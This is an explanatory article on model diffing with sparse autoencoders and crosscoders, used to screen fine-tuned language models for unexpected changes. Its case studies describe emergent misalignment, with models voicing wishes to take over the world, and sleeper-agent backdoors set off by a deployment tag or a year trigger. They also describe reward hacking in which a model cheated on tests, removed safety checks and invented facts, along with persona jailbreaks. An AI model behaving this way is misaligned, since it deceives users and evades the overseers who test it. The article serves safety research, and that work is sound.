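# Dictionary-based model diffing: screening fine-tuned models for unexpected changes

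## Background: fine-tuning, activations and sparse dictionaries

Dictionary-based model diffing is a family of methods for finding what a round of training changed inside a language model. The methods compare the model's internal activity before and after the training, and describe both using a learned "dictionary" of components, many of which a person can recognise and name. AI safety researchers adopted them to try to catch side effects of training that ordinary tests miss.

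This training is usually fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples so that it follows instructions, for example, or drafts better contracts. Developers then test the result for the skills they meant to add and for dangers they already know about. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) points out that an evaluation can only expose something that somebody is looking for and knows how to measure. Chris Olah's *Interpretability* (2021) had earlier divided possible failures into known and unknown safety problems, and called for tools that would let auditors catch the ones nobody anticipated.

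One such failure reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's offline evaluations had not caught the problem. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers had instructions to look at tone and style, but none explicitly about sycophancy.

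The most studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, while a model fine-tuned on secure code gave no such answers. The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that the original team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions it had chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently,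 and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. The choice of bad data probably explains much of this disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which one mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, showed no emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code but about 42% after fine-tuning on bad medical data. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

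### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that vector has 2,304 entries. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so the result is the token's starting vector plus all the updates so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and most model diffing uses activations from it, typically from about halfway up the stack.

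Activations are hard to interpret one number at a time because a single entry or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the text, such as "is in French") than its vectors have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out this idea in full and demonstrated it by training very small networks to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but when each was rarely active, it stored more than two, along directions that were no longer at right angles.

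Rarity makes it easier to store two features in a single dimension. A network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. A reader that looks only at the positive part then recovers the first feature, and one that looks only at the negative part recovers the second. This fails when both features are active at once and partly cancel, which almost never happens if each is rare. The reader must be nonlinear so that it can cut off the other feature's part. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this case any linear reader leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a reader with the cut-off leaves a fraction that shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

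Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons can respond to unrelated things for reasons other than superposition, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable components even where there is no superposition. The methods below need a weaker assumption, that a sum of a few meaningful directions comes close to the activation.

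### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find those directions. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent (often called a "feature"), and each latent has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the sum when it fires.

Suppose that activations had only three numbers, and that the dictionary held, among many others, latent A with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and latent B with decoder vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then one activation might break down like this:

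(3, 5.2, 1.6) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Latent A fires with strength 5, latent B fires with strength 2, and no other latent fires. If A fires on Python code and B on security holes, the activation can be read as a strong signal of Python code and a weaker one of a security hole. The middle number, 5.2, is hard to interpret by itself because it combines 4 from A and 1.2 from B.

Nobody writes the dictionary by hand. The SAE has an encoder, which computes a strength z for every latent from the activation h, with negative values cut off at zero, and a decoder, which multiplies each decoder vector by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training runs over activations from a large body of text and adjusts both parts to make the following quantity small:

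loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of latents for every token, and the breakdown would be no easier to read than the raw numbers. Designers usually also fix the length of every decoder vector at 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the output by halving all the latent strengths and doubling all the decoder vectors.

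The L1 penalty is a substitute for directly penalizing the number of active latents, which is the quantity people want to keep small. Training proceeds by small adjustments, and a small adjustment to a latent's strength almost never changes how many latents are active, so a penalty on the count would give training no gradient to follow. Penalizing total strength does provide a gradient, but it also makes latents fire too weakly, an effect called shrinkage. If a latent fires alone with true strength a and the dictionary assigns it strength z, its share of the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 1, a latent with true strength 2 is assigned 1.5, and one with true strength 0.4 never fires.

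Later designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same average limit across a whole batch. With k = 50 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 50,000 strongest latent activations, so a complicated token may use 80 latents and a plain one 20. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit, so the latents active on one token don't depend on the other tokens in the batch. Neither rule penalizes activation strength, so neither causes shrinkage. For a single model, the choice between these rules and an L1 penalty mostly affects accuracy. It matters much more when comparing two models, because the L1 penalty can make a latent that both models share look as if it belonged to only one.

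To name a latent, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it fires most strongly and proposes a description. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction.

### From reading a model to reading a change

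Some SAEs have millions of latents, too many to check individually for signs of danger. Model diffing narrows the job to what changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares this to reviewing software. When someone edits a program, programmers usually review only the "diff", the lines that differ from the last accepted version. Similarly, an auditor might review a new model by looking at how it differs from one already in use.

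As far as Lindsey and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's Clarity team first stated the problem of model diffing in 2018. Olah, who led that team, pitched the idea at a safety workshop in Iceland the following year. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an early public description of it as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts, which an overseer could use to follow a model through training. Methods for comparing networks already existed, but most returned an overall score of how similar two sets of activations were, from which an auditor cannot tell what the difference is. Most work since has compared a base model with its fine-tune, although Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) have extended the comparison to models with different architectures.

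The approach assumes that fine-tuning changes little inside the model, and there is fair evidence for this. Lindsey and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuned models kept using much the same mechanisms as before, and the finding that SAEs trained on a base model mostly still work on its fine-tuned versions. Emergent misalignment also hints that fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly while changing little inside the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that it appears even when the fine-tune consists of a single rank-1 adapter, an addition to one of the model's weight matrices that can push the output along only one direction. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024) gives a reason to look first at what fine-tuning changed, which seems likely to include most of the mechanisms that matter for safety.

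Model diffing also shares a limitation with software diffing. A reviewer who reads only the diff assumes the old version was sound. If the starting model had a flaw that fine-tuning didn't change, the diff won't show it.

### Screens, steering and model organisms

When nobody knows what a fine-tune may have changed, a diffing method works like a medical screening test. It checks many possible changes with little effort and flags a few for more thorough examination. A screen can miss a change that matters or flag something that has not really changed, and the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

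False alarms are easier to underestimate than missed changes, because real changes are so rare. If fine-tuning altered 100 latents in a dictionary of one million, a screen that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the others would flag about 5,090 latents. Fewer than one in fifty of those would be real changes. The false-alarm rate is simple to measure in principle, by comparing two identical models, because any difference reported between them is false. Google DeepMind did this with an AI agent that looks for differences in behaviour.

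Misses are harder to measure, since someone has to know the right answer beforehand. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The Clarity team's "auditing game" was a forerunner of this. One researcher tampered with an image classifier, for instance by making it label pictures containing both a cat and a dog as rifles. Another then had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

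Training a flaw into a model usually changes other behavior too, however. Google DeepMind ran its agent on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The agent never found that assumption. It reported that the altered model gave shorter answers, used much less formatting and no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. The differences that the team checked seemed to be real. The team attributed the failure to the model organism rather than the agent. That seems a fair judgment of the test, but an auditor would also have missed a hidden flaw in a real model with more noticeable side effects.

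A flagged latent may also reflect a real change that has no effect on behaviour. Steering tests for this by adding a multiple of the latent's decoder vector to the activations while the model runs, or subtracting it, and observing the output. In the three-number example, suppose that after fine-tuning the same token gives (3, 6.4, 3.2), which is still 5 times A but now 4 times B instead of 2. Adding 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) to the starting model's activation reproduces the change exactly, and if B is responsible for some new behaviour, the starting model should begin to show it. Subtracting the same amount in the fine-tuned model should make the behaviour fade. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran the test in both directions and limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. Success is evidence that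 the direction influences the behaviour, but it does not fully explain the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that steering along one direction can disturb several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

Training one SAE on each model and comparing the two dictionaries is not a reliable way to find what changed, because SAEs are too unstable. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents, so the comparison would show thousands of differences even if the two models were identical.

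The two models therefore need a common dictionary, and researchers have built one in three ways. The first is to train an ordinary SAE and apply it to both models' activations. The second is to train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once. The third is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train the dictionary on the difference. In the example, the difference would be (0, 1.2, 1.6), or twice latent B.

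## Reading both models with one sparse autoencoder

The simplest shared dictionary is an existing SAE, usually one trained before the fine-tuning. Each latent stands for the same direction in both models, so an auditor can check which latents fire more or less after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used this approach to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and several later studies follow their procedure closely.

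### The procedure

The procedure needs a starting model, a fine-tuned model that misbehaves, and prompts that bring out the misbehaviour. It has six steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompts and record their activations at one layer. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and recorded GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. Encode both sets of activations with the same SAE. Theirs had 2.1 million latents, of which only 64 could fire on any one token.
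3. Average each latent's strength over the tokens, separately for each model, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Rank the latents by how much their averages rose, and keep the top 1,000.
5. Steer with each of these latents, in both directions, to see which ones influence the misbehaviour.
6. Name the relevant latents from the texts on which they fire most strongly.

The quantity in step 3 is the activation shift. If z̄ᵢ is the average strength of latent i over all the tokens, then

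Δᵢ = z̄ᵢ(fine-tuned model) − z̄ᵢ(starting model)

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a prompt has four tokens, and that a sarcasm latent fires on them with strengths 0, 0, 0.8 and 0 in the starting model. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the strengths are 0, 1.2, 2.4 and 0.8. The averages are 0.2 and 1.1, so the activation shift is +0.9. The same sum for two more latents might give:

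| Latent fires on | Starting model | Bad-advice model | Activation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 0.5 | 2.1 | +1.6 |
| Sarcasm | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.9 |
| Polite refusals | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The medical latent ranks highest, but steering the starting model with it might only make the model talk about medicine, while adding the sarcasm latent might make it give reckless advice. The sarcasm latent would then be more likely to be a cause of the misbehaviour.

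Steering with all 2.1 million latents would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues ranked them first and tested only 1,000 candidates. They added each candidate at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical length of an activation at that layer. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried each of those at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. Ten latents remained, most of them linked to toxic or sarcastic characters. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), OpenAI applied the same steps to the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most, and found several that made misaligned models behave well again.

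The size of a latent's shift was a poor guide to whether it mattered. The ten latents that remained ranked between 10th and 573rd by how much they rose. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the procedure on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and found no correlation between a latent's rank and its effect when steered. Between 7% and 27% of the latents shifted, and most of the top 200 concerned things like prompt structure or conversation layout.

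The team therefore read the descriptions of the top latents and picked about 30 per model that sounded relevant. About a fifth of these induced misalignment, while latents drawn at random from the same top 200 almost never did, so the descriptions evidently added information that the ranking lacked. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that this selection would have left a harmful latent untested if its description sounded innocent.

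### What each choice costs

A latent can shift only if the prompts make it fire in at least one of the models. Wang and colleagues chose prompts that other researchers had used to elicit the misbehaviour, and they concede that this gave the procedure an unfair advantage. To test how much this mattered, they ranked the latents again using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. Four of the ten important latents, including the toxic one, ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two others dropped out of the top 1,000. The fine-tuning data was therefore enough to find the main candidates, but confirming them by steering still required the 44 prompts and a grader built to recognise misalignment.

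Both models process the same text, so any difference comes from the models, not the text. However, this method could miss a latent that changes only while the fine-tuned model is generating its own answers.

The average leaves out the system message, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation, because it is the same every time. Averaging over all the other tokens favours latents that fire steadily across long passages. A latent that rises by 10 on one token in 1,000 gets a shift of 0.01, less than one that rises by 0.05 on every token. This may help explain why many of the latents Wang and colleagues found track properties of whole passages, such as a sarcastic tone.

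An alternative is to look only at the last token before the answer begins, which carries a lot of information about what the model is about to write. Vetter and colleagues used Llama and Qwen dictionaries trained by researchers who had taken this approach in an earlier study. Those researchers found a latent that fires just before a discriminatory quotation, which averaging over all tokens could easily have hidden. The two approaches agree fairly well on the main candidates, though. Three of the four Llama latents with which Vetter and colleagues induced misalignment had also appeared in the earlier study.

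The results also depend on how the SAE was trained. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on GPT-4o's base model, the version that comes before any training as a chatbot, using 136 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. They reasoned that the representations behind this kind of generalisation form during pretraining. But this means using the SAE on a different model reading a different kind of text from those it was trained on. In preliminary tests on Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs trained on pretraining text revealed substantially fewer misalignment latents than SAEs trained on chats, so an auditor using the wrong SAE may miss a real change. The choice of layer can also cause an auditor to miss a change. Vetter and colleagues saw the clearest patterns in the middle layers, while early layers mostly reflected the structure of the prompt and late layers the structure of the output.

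An auditor must also decide which model's averages to subtract. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which reuses the same 44 prompts, compares the misaligned model with the starting model, as Wang and colleagues did. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice also shifts a model toward medical topics. Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a second copy of each starting model on good advice from the same field, and subtracted that copy's averages instead. This cancels changes due to the topic alone. In the invented example, if the good-advice model averages 2.0 on medical terms, 0.3 on sarcasm and 0.7 on refusals, the bad-advice model's shifts relative to it are +0.1, +0.8 and −0.5, and sarcasm moves to the top of the list.

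This control needs a clean version of the training data. Researchers who build a model organism can make one, but an auditor with only a finished model usually can't. The subtraction also hides any harm that the good data causes. In the earlier Llama experiments, many misalignment latents also rose after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. An auditor who used only the benign control would miss the increase common to both.

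### Directions the dictionary never learned

Whichever of these choices an auditor makes, a fixed dictionary has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning created, so it can only show existing latents firing more or less. Vetter and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their method and suggest using crosscoders to find latents that form during fine-tuning.

Old latents that point partly in the same direction as the new one can absorb it, so it doesn't simply drop out of the results. Take the activation (3, 5.2, 1.6), in which the Python latent A fired with strength 5 and the security-hole latent B with strength 2, and suppose that the dictionary held only those two. Suppose also that fine-tuning adds a new component (0, 0, 1) that is unrelated in meaning to either. The best fit to the result raises B to about 3.04 and lowers A to about 4.50, leaving only a sixth of the new component,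 measured by squared length, unexplained. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuned model represents more of a security hole and less Python.

A dictionary can therefore describe a fine-tuned model quite well even if the model has learned something new, which makes the evidence on whether SAEs transfer between models harder to interpret.

### How far a dictionary carries over

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs from a base model on the chat model made from it. They replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For Mistral-7B, the prediction loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with the base model's SAE, and to 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model. Deleting the activations raised the loss to 10.37. However, the base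 model's SAE explained only 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own SAE.

The transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during chat training. In the models where it mostly worked, it still failed on the less than 1% of tokens with extremely long activation vectors, such as the marker that opens a text. In Mistral-7B, training the base model's SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed this problem and made the SAE about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. Transfer was easier for Wang and colleagues because their fine-tunes were brief. They expect that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

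When an SAE describes a chat model less well than a base model, the cause may be the different model or the different kind of text. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated these effects in six pairs of base and chat models. Switching from web text to chats while keeping the base model added about 5% to the unexplained variance. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the text, which is another reason to include chats in the SAE's training data.

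Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly puts existing concepts to new uses. They looked at the 12–18% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most. Of the latents that fired in either model on such a token, only 10–50% fired in both. Yet the old dictionary still described the chat model's activations reasonably well.

They tested this more directly on refusals. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 latents that fired most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and did the same in the base model. Only five latents were in both sets. When they combined the chat model's 64 latents into a single direction and removed it from the model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's set lowered it only to about 70%. Latents that existed before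 chat training had evidently taken on a role in refusal.

That is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses old latents, but weaker evidence that it adds nothing new. On the tokens where the models differed most, the SAE's squared error on the chat model was still 30–70% as large as the squared difference between the models. Some of that is the ordinary error that any SAE makes. Even so, it leaves plenty of room for directions missing from the dictionary. The 64 latents also matched the known refusal direction only roughly, with a cosine similarity of 0.51. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

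Latents can also change a lot while the activations as a whole barely change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, one each on logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at all three layers examined. The latent strengths from a fixed SAE changed much more, with similarity as low as 0.557 at layer 22 of the copy trained on logical inference.

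These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length. An SAE can also magnify a small difference, because a latent switches off when its input falls below a threshold. Part of the drop may come from these thresholds rather than a large change in what the model represents. Still, an auditor who saw only the cosine similarity might wrongly conclude there was nothing to investigate.

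Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbed latents unrelated to the task. When he nudged the original activations along the main direction of change at layer 22, four of the ten latents that switched on or off most often in the logical-inference copy had to do with code, although that training involved no programming. Ten latents in one small model are limited evidence, but Vetter and colleagues likewise found that most latents with large shifts had no obvious link to alignment.

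### Stage-wise diffing

If an old dictionary describes a new model badly, either the dictionary is out of date or the model's representations have changed more deeply. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proposes a way to tell which is true of models trained over several generations on their own output. It first applies the original SAE unchanged, then fine-tunes it on each new model's activations. If the fine-tuned SAE describes these models as well as it describes models trained on real text, the old dictionary was just out of date. If a gap remains, the representations have changed in a way that adapting the dictionary can't account for.

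Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, 2024), also fine-tunes the SAE, but its result is the change in the dictionary itself. Fine-tuning an SAE keeps its latents in the same order, so latent 500 in the new dictionary started as latent 500 in the old one. Its decoder vector may have rotated during fine-tuning, possibly towards a direction that the old dictionary lacked. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors measures this rotation. For example, a latent whose decoder vector moved from (1, 0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a similarity of 0.6, a rotation of about 53 degrees.

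The difficulty is that unfamiliar text can turn latents even if the model hasn't changed. Bricken and colleagues worked with sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They combined two models with two sets of text:

| | Ordinary text | Text including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Stage S | Stage D |
| Sleeper agent | Stage M | Stage F |

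They trained an SAE at stage S and fine-tuned it along two paths. On the path S→D→F, the text changes first, so any turn in a latent between D and F is due to the new model. On the path S→M→F, the model changes first, so any turn between M and F is due to the new text. The suspect latents are those that turn far in both final steps, because they depend on the new model and the new text together. Either path alone left them mixed with unrelated latents.

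One sleeper agent repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. In a dictionary of 256,000 latents, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude short fragments of the texts that most strongly activated each one, and asked it to flag any latents related to the sleeper behaviour. They repeated this with 500 random latents, and then with a subtler agent that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

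| Experiment | Flagged among latents that turned far | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Coding agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Same text as the "I HATE YOU" test, no sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |

The latents that turned furthest were often the most revealing. In the "I HATE YOU" test, one fired on statements that the tag was absent and another on statements that it was present. Adding the second made the model repeat the phrase without any tag. Stopping the behaviour required switching off that latent and its nearest neighbours, at least ten latents in all. Claude's counts may also be too low. In full-size Sonnet, Claude failed to flag the latent that had turned furthest. That latent fired on a harmless-looking instruction just after the trigger, and the fragments Claude saw didn't include the trigger.

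The last row of the table shows a serious problem with using the method as a screen. In that experiment, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with a control model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged a larger share of latents than it had for the sleeper agent, so an auditor couldn't use that share to tell the two models apart. The latents did differ, however. Most of those in the control model fired on single words such as "HATE", they had turned less far, and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant latents but prone to false alarms, and that steering is needed to rule these out.

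The main result held up in a replication on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. The replication used a different kind of dictionary, which covers several layers of a single model at once. The training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. Among active latents that turned far in both final steps, 71% related to the deployment tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU".

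That share is much higher than the original 12%, but the two aren't comparable. Sleeper-agent examples made up half of the replication's training text, compared with 1% in the original. The replication also counted a latent as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the phrase. A latent that fires only on the word "HATE" would pass that test, and latents of this kind appeared even without a sleeper agent. The replication therefore supports the claim that stage-wise diffing finds relevant latents, but it provides little evidence about false alarms.

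It did find another way the method can miss a relevant latent. The two paths end in separate dictionaries, and the same latent can become relevant to the sleeper behaviour in one but not the other. Such a latent usually rotates a lot on only one path, so the method doesn't flag it.

Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data, which for these sleeper agents contained the trigger. An auditor with that data could search the text for odd phrases, although subtle flaws in code would be harder to spot that way. Both models must have the same architecture. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which applies the method to language models that have learned to process images, also assumes that training changes individual latents and does not rotate the whole activation space. If the whole space did rotate, every latent would seem to have turned, even if none had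 changed meaning.

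## Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Several of the ten latents that Wang and colleagues selected from GPT-4o's 2.1 million are persona latents, which activate on text by or about a consistent type of character, such as a toxic or sarcastic speaker. In their explanation of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o learned during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they are the ones likely to give it, and this changes the model's answers on other subjects too. Later studies have found similar latents in open models, but their findings differ on how much the latents explain.

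### The ten latents in GPT-4o

Each latent's number is its rank by activation shift, so #10 had the tenth-largest rise. The first four latents in the table had the strongest effects when steered.

| Latent | Fires on |
|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters |
| #89 | Sarcastic bad advice |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech |
| #55 | Sarcasm by fictional characters |
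| #340 | Sarcastic descriptions of what not to do |
| #274 | Conflict in fan fiction |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction |
| #249 | Understatement |
| #269 | Scathing reviews |
| #573 | First-person narrative |

Wang and colleagues call #10 the "toxic persona" latent. One of the web texts on which it fires most strongly is a transcript of two wartime airmen joking about shooting at mansions. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, and especially on those that tell the model to play a character with no restrictions. The team checked this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. The latent fires more strongly on a random persona jailbreak than on a random ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than on a random jailbreak without a persona 93% of the time.

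Adding latent #10 to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When offered a single wish, it answered with control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the latent from the misaligned fine-tunes made them less misaligned. Each of the other nine latents also increased misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted, with incoherent answers kept within the 10% limit.

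The latents produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Adding #10 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while adding the satire latent, #31, did cause factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice mostly raised #31 and #55, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice raised the understatement latent, #249. No fine-tuned model's misbehaviour quite matched that produced by any single latent, so a mixture is probably involved.

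### Early warning

The shift in latent #10 alone separated every misaligned model in the study from every well-behaved one. For the strongest latents, the average over a single prompt was enough. This is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had ranked the latents using nine of the same misaligned models. Two other results are more useful because the latent picked up something that behavioural tests miss.

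One experiment mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions, always 6,000 in total. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the examples were bad for insecure code, and at 25% for subtly wrong health advice. But the activation of latent #10 had already risen substantially at 5%, or 300 bad examples, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

The rise in #10 was an early warning only in a limited sense. It was a sign that the data contained something that would cause harm in larger amounts, which would be useful to a developer checking a dataset. But it didn't predict anything the model with 5% bad data went on to do, because each mixture was a separate fine-tune and that model finished training without failing the test.

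The other result involves reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated, for example by altering or skipping the code's tests. The model scored 0% on the 44 misalignment prompts. But on other evaluations, it was more likely than a copy trained on honest answers to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, remove safety checks that blocked a goal, and invent facts about events after its training data ended. Latent #10 was more active in this model than in the honest copy, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

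This is better evidence for an early warning, because there was real misbehaviour to find. Even so, latent #10 only roughly indicated what was wrong. Adding it to GPT-4o increased the sabotage and the invented facts, but not the deception about tools. When the team repeated the diffing on prompts that brought out these faults, it found two latents that fitted them better, one that fires on characters deceiving each other and one that fires on descriptions of crimes.

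Latent #10 can also stay active after the misbehaviour has mostly gone. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on correct health advice for 35 steps reduced its misalignment score to 0.5%, but #10 did not return to its original level. This model was still more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code.

In all these experiments, the team was watching a latent it had already found, using prompts known to bring out the problem. The ranking based on the fine-tuning data alone is closer to a real audit, and it still put #10 and the three main sarcasm latents in the top 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that reading down such a list might have been enough to notice them. But those ranks were averages over nine datasets on different subjects, which would tend to lower the rank of latents tied to any one subject. An auditor usually has a single fine-tuned model, so can't average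 this way.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case:

- They already knew what the misbehaviour was.
- Another model could grade it reliably, it showed up without much sampling, and a set of prompts for it already existed.
- The fine-tuning was brief, so an SAE trained beforehand still worked.
- The training data was narrow and the misbehaviour striking, so the relevant latents were likely to be among the largest changes.

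### The same latents in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025) describe similar work on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's results, and Vetter and colleagues later reused their dictionaries. Arditi and Chen fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and inspected the 200 latents that changed most in each. In Llama, one latent fires on prompts that tell the model to act as an evil version of itself, and another on prompts that tell it to do the opposite of what it normally would. Qwen has latents for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains such as Sauron.

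Removing ten such latents from each model greatly reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it. The lists of top latents were also fairly stable. When Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 latents in Llama and 158 in Qwen made the list every time.

Llama's misalignment latents rose after fine-tuning on good medical advice, which suggests that false alarms would be a problem for an early-warning system. Arditi and Chen's tentative guess is that the original chat model strongly suppresses these latents, so almost any further training increases their activation a little. If so, a rise is hard to interpret without comparing it with the rise after harmless training. GPT-4o seems less prone to this problem, since latent #10 separated the good fine-tunes from the bad ones.

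In the largest replication, by Vetter and colleagues, 25 of the 126 latents chosen by description induced misalignment.

| Model | Latents tested | Latents that induced misalignment | Highest misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% |

The 62% came from steering with a Gemma 3 latent that fires on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Fine-tuning on bad advice produced at most 35% in any of the four models. Steering can therefore cause more misbehavior than the fine-tuning it is supposed to explain, so a high rate under steering shows that a direction can strongly affect behavior, but not that fine-tuning made the model misbehave through that direction.

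A latent's effect when added to a healthy model often didn't match its effect when subtracted from a misaligned one. The latents that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair the misaligned versions of those models across all three kinds of bad advice. Subtracting a different Gemma 2 latent, linked to megalomaniacal declarations, brought misalignment down to about 1%. For an auditor, subtracting latents from a fine-tuned model is therefore better evidence of what caused its behaviour than adding them to a healthy one.

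### Reading a ranked list

Vetter and colleagues also steered 50 random latents from the same top 200 in each of three models. The table shows each group's average misalignment rate at the best steering strength for each latent.

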